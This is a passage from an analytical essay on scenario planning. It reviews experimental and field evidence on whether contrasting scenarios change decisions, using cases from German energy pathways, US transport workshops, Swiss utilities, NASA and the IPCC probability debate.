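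Both stories also assume that Germany's neighbours cooperate. By 2050 Germany imports about 20% of its electricity in Pathway A and 34% in Pathway B, and other countries help to raise the carbon price in both. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may partly reflect the European models they used. To find out which shared policies are robust, an adviser would need at least one more scenario, in which the neighbours refuse to cooperate and the target is in doubt. The task force would probably still be worth having, since Germany would need its own power lines, but buying up permits would be much more expensive if Germany did it alone.

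Even as thought experiments, the scenarios help identify decisions that close off a route. In Pathway A, once the guaranteed prices end, owners take down many of their old solar panels instead of replacing them, and citizens become less involved in the transition. Switching to Pathway B would then be hard. A government that has not chosen between the routes could keep a small scheme for rooftop panels and also pay for one carbon capture plant to find out whether Pathway A is feasible. Both would cost money, and one would probably prove unnecessary.

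The two routes also begin differently. Pathway B starts with a broad public debate about what the electricity system should look like, followed by a plan. In Pathway A nobody makes such a choice, and the government has no clear vision. Large companies gradually persuade it to raise the offshore target, move support for solar power abroad and pay for back-up gas plants. These differences would be hard to see in the physical system at first, because the stories are nearly the same until 2019 and new policies take years to have an effect. The earliest signs of Pathway A are therefore the government's decisions. An adviser could list these decisions in advance and, as each one comes up, ask ministers whether they also want the rest of the route.

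## Whether contrasting scenarios change what decision-makers do

A minister can read very different scenarios and then do what she would have done without them. Researchers have seldom tested how often this happens. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios and that few have been tested for effectiveness. Most existing experiments measure how people judge the future, and only some measure what they choose.

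### Confidence and bias

Early experiments tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and give a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. In 1996, by contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of, for example, the murder rate in Chicago.

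Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the conflict: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject. It is also unclear why the students' ranges widened. Schoemaker suggested the conjunction fallacy, in which a story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people widen their range to include it. Derbyshire's team failed to extend his finding in a similar experiment. In a reply to Schoemaker, Derbyshire (2023) agrees that the 1993 paper did not directly test the conjunction fallacy explanation.

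A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, and it doesn't show which policy someone would choose. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) comes closer to measuring decisions by testing framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so this result may partly reflect how much they liked the exercise.

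### Experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which experts advised American transport agencies that were planning investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert judged the investments in an online survey without having seen any scenario. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario. At the workshop, the experts discussed their scenarios in groups and judged the investments again. In the afternoon, all the groups compared their results, and everyone gave a final judgement.

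Experts at two workshops revised more than half of their judgements, but their confidence hardly changed. At the first, held at an ocean port, they revised 198 of 285 judgements between the survey and the end of the workshop, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At the second, for a state transport department, they revised 189 of 343. Support for making the investments fell from 80% of judgements to 73%, with no significant change in confidence.

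The direction of the changes is more informative. After each of the port's experts worked with a single scenario, 63% of their revised judgements about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all revised judgements. For investments wasteful in the scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. This result is partly circular, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful or wasteful. Still, the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so an adviser who shows officials only one scenario may be pushing them towards the options that look useful in it.

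The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether people choose more flexible plans after comparing several scenarios. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, the experts picked one of four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money without yet deciding how to spend it:

| Strategy | Before any scenario | After comparing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
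| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Scenario writers hope for this kind of change, though half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed immediate investment in any future. Only 27 people made all 351 recommendations, but the statistical tests treat the recommendations as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is. There was also no control group, so the experts might have changed their minds because they spent a day talking to other experts, not because of the scenarios.

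*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared two groups that used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. One group's tool presented scenarios and the other's presented forecasts. The groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group significantly more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the whole range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Whether their choices were better depends on how likely those futures were, since a robust strategy usually gives up some benefit in good conditions.

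Scenarios may help least where they are most needed, among people whose old strategy has served them very well. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to it, but the exercise worked less well for those who had been very successful with the old one. Derbyshire's team describes a 2000 experiment by Audia and colleagues that also tested the effect of past success. All participants had the same task, but some saw figures showing that their organisation had done well in the past, while others saw figures showing that it had done badly. Those who saw good results were less likely to see that the strategy had to change.

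### The experiment that is missing

These experiments compared scenarios with forecasts, with other planning tools, with no scenarios or with people's earlier opinions. None tested whether the amount of contrast between scenarios matters. Phadnis and colleagues drew all their sets from the same four scenarios, made with the four-box method, so they could not show whether scenarios that differed less would have worked just as well.

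The nearest thing to a test of contrast concerns the people who write scenarios. In the four-box method, writers usually choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked 264 graduates, recruited online, for high and low values of the median British house price a year ahead. Depending on their group, the participants had to give "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. They worked from a diagram of the forces that affect house prices, in either a simple or a complex version. The current price was £264,244. The table gives the average gap between their high and low values:

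| Wording | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 |

For estimates of house prices, the gap was 0.66 standard deviations wider with "surprising" than with "plausible", a fairly large effect. For estimates of monthly Covid-19 deaths, it was only 0.29 standard deviations wider, and this was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" differed slightly for house prices and not significantly for deaths. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference.

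So a writer who wants more contrast can probably get some by changing one word in the instructions. But the participants were not experts, no one had to make a decision with the results, and wider ranges are not necessarily more useful.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of officials the same number of scenarios, of the same length and quality. One group would read close variations on a theme, and the other would read scenarios that differ on the factors that affect the policy. Both groups would choose from the same options, and the researchers would calculate the regret of each choice in futures that neither group had read about. A third group, given very extreme scenarios, could show whether too much contrast puts people off. Without such an experiment, the case for contrast rests on logic, such as the harbour board's need to separate trade from steam, and on evidence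 about how people use scenarios at work.

### How people use scenarios at work

For *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo?* (2023), Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer interviewed 22 people at 20 Swiss electricity utilities in 2019. Switzerland had decided to phase out nuclear power, which supplied about a third of its electricity, so these companies had good reason to think about different futures. The interviewees knew of 40 scenario studies between them and nine each on average, but 13 of the 22 had used three or fewer. Only two said that they or their company regularly looked for new studies.

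Most chose studies based on who published them. They trusted organisations with a long record of publishing scenarios, such as the International Energy Agency, Shell and BP, even though they assumed that each promoted its own interests. They thought research institutes were the least biased but also the least influential, and rarely used their work. Most judged a scenario's credibility by how well it matched their own expectations of the future. A few, mainly at large utilities with their own modellers, checked the data and assumptions instead.

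Believing only the scenarios that match one's expectations largely defeats the purpose of a contrasting set. A manager who expects steady growth in solar power, and believes only the scenarios that include it, will finish reading with the same view and more confidence in it. Only one interviewee described testing company strategy against extreme scenarios. Five took figures from the scenarios for their own calculations, and two used scenarios to justify decisions. Many of the interviewees came from an industry association's list of people with a known interest in scenarios, so scenario use is probably lower elsewhere in the industry.

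Making scenarios compulsory does not guarantee that anyone uses them properly. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a study by Wade and colleagues of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as a formality. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed, and only some showed a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. Companies may do more than they publish, but investors can't see it.

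In one government case, scenarios influenced an organisation slowly, even though its leaders first rejected them. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long led American human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that connected NASA with private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. But the integrator idea gained support during and after the retreat, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist.

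González and Heracleous, whose study Chermack and colleagues also summarise, credit the scenarios with starting this change. One of the researchers had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, which gave the team unusual access but made it harder to be impartial. Private spaceflight grew quickly in the same period, so the centre might have changed course without any scenarios.

### How readers lose the contrast

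Some readers treat the middle scenario as a forecast. Writing two or four scenarios avoids having a middle one. This helps when the scenarios lie along one line, such as low, medium and high growth, but readers can still pick whichever of four seems most realistic. It also would not have helped with the Dutch motorways, where analysts published only the scenario with the most traffic and called it middle-range. A rule that every cost-benefit analysis must show results for all the scenarios would have revealed the problem. Nobody seems to have tested either remedy in an experiment.

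Some decision-makers choose the scenarios that suit them. The Randstad planners used two high-growth scenarios partly because they wanted high growth. Wade and colleagues warn that Australian companies can choose favourable climate scenarios in the same way, because the rules leave so much open. They propose clearer standards and six questions for managers, on matters such as the scenarios' purpose, their assumptions and the decisions they should inform. Clearer standards would make selective reporting easier to detect, but they can also lead more companies to treat reporting as a formality.

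Even success stories can involve relying too heavily on one scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* mentions a company whose management invested in retail locations because one scenario convinced it. The investment may have been a good decision, but a single persuasive scenario is a poor reason for it, because the managers also needed to know how the shops would do in the others.

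The transport workshops included a possible remedy for this. The researchers, not the experts, decided who worked on which scenario, and each group had to explain to the others which investments were useful in its scenario and which were wasteful. The groups then looked together for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The shift towards flexible strategies came after this comparison. This shift is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but it is weak because there was no control group.

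Readers who dismiss the extreme scenario are the hardest to persuade. In the first two transport workshops, experts who had been most certain of a judgement changed it only about 36% of the time after working with a scenario, compared with 56% and 71% for all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that, to influence senior people who know their industry well, scenarios may need strong, detailed arguments for how the future could come about. This is another reason for the adviser to keep a long version, even if most readers get a short one.

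Involving leaders from the start may also help. Half the Swiss interviewees thought people had to help develop a scenario to understand how it produced its results. NASA's leaders rejected a set of scenarios that others had written for them. But leaders who write the scenarios themselves may remove whatever they find unrealistic, as NASA's did at the retreat. Leaders could instead choose the questions and challenge the drafts, while an independent team decides which futures to include.

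*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful scenario exercise with a failed one and suggests that interviewing participants beforehand may show how receptive an organisation will be. Warning signs include defending a failing strategy, putting off a difficult decision and passing responsibility to somebody else. Two cases are too few to establish a reliable test, but the interviews take little time compared with writing a set of scenarios.

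Some misreadings are deliberate. Lempert points out that decision-makers may try to look more confident than they are to raise their standing, or emphasise uncertainty to block an action they oppose. Better scenarios will not remove these motives, but publishing how each option performs in every scenario makes them harder to hide.

### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published its emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that this was a mistake, because users would supply their own, probably worse ones. Lempert summarises Schneider's side as arguing that people need to know how likely each future is before they can choose between policies, and that the experts who wrote the scenarios have a responsibility to share the best information they have.

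Many users of the IPCC's scenarios estimated the probability of an outcome by counting the scenarios in which it occurred. An estimate made this way depends on how the writers divided possible futures into scenarios. For example, if a harbour board has three scenarios and trade grows in two of them, a member who counts will put the chance of growth at 67%. If the adviser then splits the stagnation scenario into two versions, the estimate falls to 50% without any new information about trade.

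The Swiss interviews also support Schneider's prediction. Nine of the 22 interviewees wanted scenarios to come with likelihoods, and another said it was his job as a reader to give each study a probability. Decision-makers may be poor at this. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, notes that political psychologists often find such officials too certain of their judgements, while other scholars think their professional culture makes them too cautious. In either case, the probabilities decision-makers supply would be wrong, and scenario writers could not see or correct the errors.

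Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied that the numbers would be spurious. A weather forecaster can check thousands of past forecasts against what happened, but the twenty-first century happens only once, so nobody can measure how often countries would cooperate on climate policy. Giving such a future a probability of 30% would only express an opinion, although the figure would look like a measurement.

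Lempert adds practical objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios. In a heated debate, people may argue about the probabilities instead of the policies, or use a disputed probability as an excuse to reject the whole analysis. If they accept the probabilities, they may forget how rough the estimates are and plan for too narrow a range of futures. He also cites a remark attributed to Herman Kahn, "the most likely scenario isn't," meaning that a detailed scenario can be likelier than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely.

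The two views call for different kinds of contrast:

| | With probabilities | Without probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What each scenario stands for | A group of similar futures with a share of the total probability | A set of conditions that the policy might have to face |
| When the contrast is adequate | The groups include every future with a significant probability and do not overlap | The set includes every condition that could change the advice |
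| What near-duplicates do | They must share the probability of one group | They waste the reader's time and distort any count |
| How an extreme scenario earns its place | It is likely enough, or harmful enough, to affect the average result | It is possible and makes a policy fail |

Schneider's view therefore makes it more important to describe broad groups of futures instead of single detailed stories. The opposing view gives the adviser more freedom to include strange futures, but the adviser must also do more to explain why they are included, because without a probability a reader can take an extreme scenario for a prediction or dismiss it as fantasy.

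Lempert explains part of the disagreement by separating two tasks. The first is to define the problem, the goals and the options. Probabilities can hinder this task because they encourage people to ignore unlikely futures before thinking about them. The second is to choose between options, which is hard without some idea of the odds. Companies often use scenarios only for the first task. Governments find it harder to limit them to that use, because people treat published scenarios as arguments for or against a policy.

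Schneider was right about what users do, but experts' numbers would not necessarily be much better. For most policy advice, the adviser can avoid the choice by leaving out probabilities while people look for options, then asking how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. The 20% threshold for the ministry choosing between policies A, B and C is an example.

### Scenarios that stay close to the present

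Scenario sets often include less change than later occurs. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Hart-Rudman commission on US national security warned of terrorism on that scale. Lempert reports that the commission looked at 20 scenario studies of American security and found that all of them extended current concerns and none dealt with surprise. Similarly, nearly all the old British energy scenarios failed to include low demand. By contrast, the six global sets that Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues measured were relatively diverse, although a diversity score covers only the factors that somebody has listed.

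Scenario sets often leave basic institutions unchanged. In both Dutch transport stories, people travel very differently by 2050, yet governments still tax drivers and carmakers still sell cars to private buyers. The British and German electricity scenarios change who owns power stations, but both routes in each pair are designed to meet the same official target. Keeping institutions fixed is reasonable for scenarios that look only a few years ahead, such as the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030, but riskier over fifty years. For example, scenarios written in 1800 that varied only the ships would have missed the rise of large shipping companies.

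The instruction to make scenarios plausible may be partly responsible. Derbyshire and colleagues found that people understood "plausible" much as they understood "probable", and other research they cite suggests that people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what has already happened. By that standard, a new institution looks less plausible than a new machine. Braunreiter and colleagues warn that scenario users may also keep attention on a limited range of futures by relying on familiar publishers and on one another's opinions. Three years after their interviews, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the closure of many French nuclear plants for repairs disrupted European energy in ways that a wider range of scenarios might have prepared people for.

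More extreme scenario sets can lose readers at first, as NASA's experience suggests, but this drawback is a poor reason to remove a future that could change the advice. NASA's leaders rejected a scenario because it conflicted with their experience, not because it was far-fetched. A private company, SpaceX, has carried NASA astronauts into orbit since 2020. A milder version of the scenario might have left out the one idea the leaders needed. The case also shows that rejection at a meeting doesn't have to be final.

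Presentation can reduce that drawback. Lempert argues that people find scenarios less threatening than predictions, because they can explore an uncomfortable future without first agreeing that it will happen. People who disagree may also accept a set of scenarios more easily if each can find their own expectations in it. This suggests putting a familiar scenario beside the strange one and explaining step by step how the two diverge. For the transport ministry, the strange one might be a future in which cities ban private cars from their streets and residents pay for travel through local taxes. The story could begin with parking charges the ministry already knows and show which decisions lead from there to the ban, so that an official who finds the ending absurd can say which step she doesn't believe.
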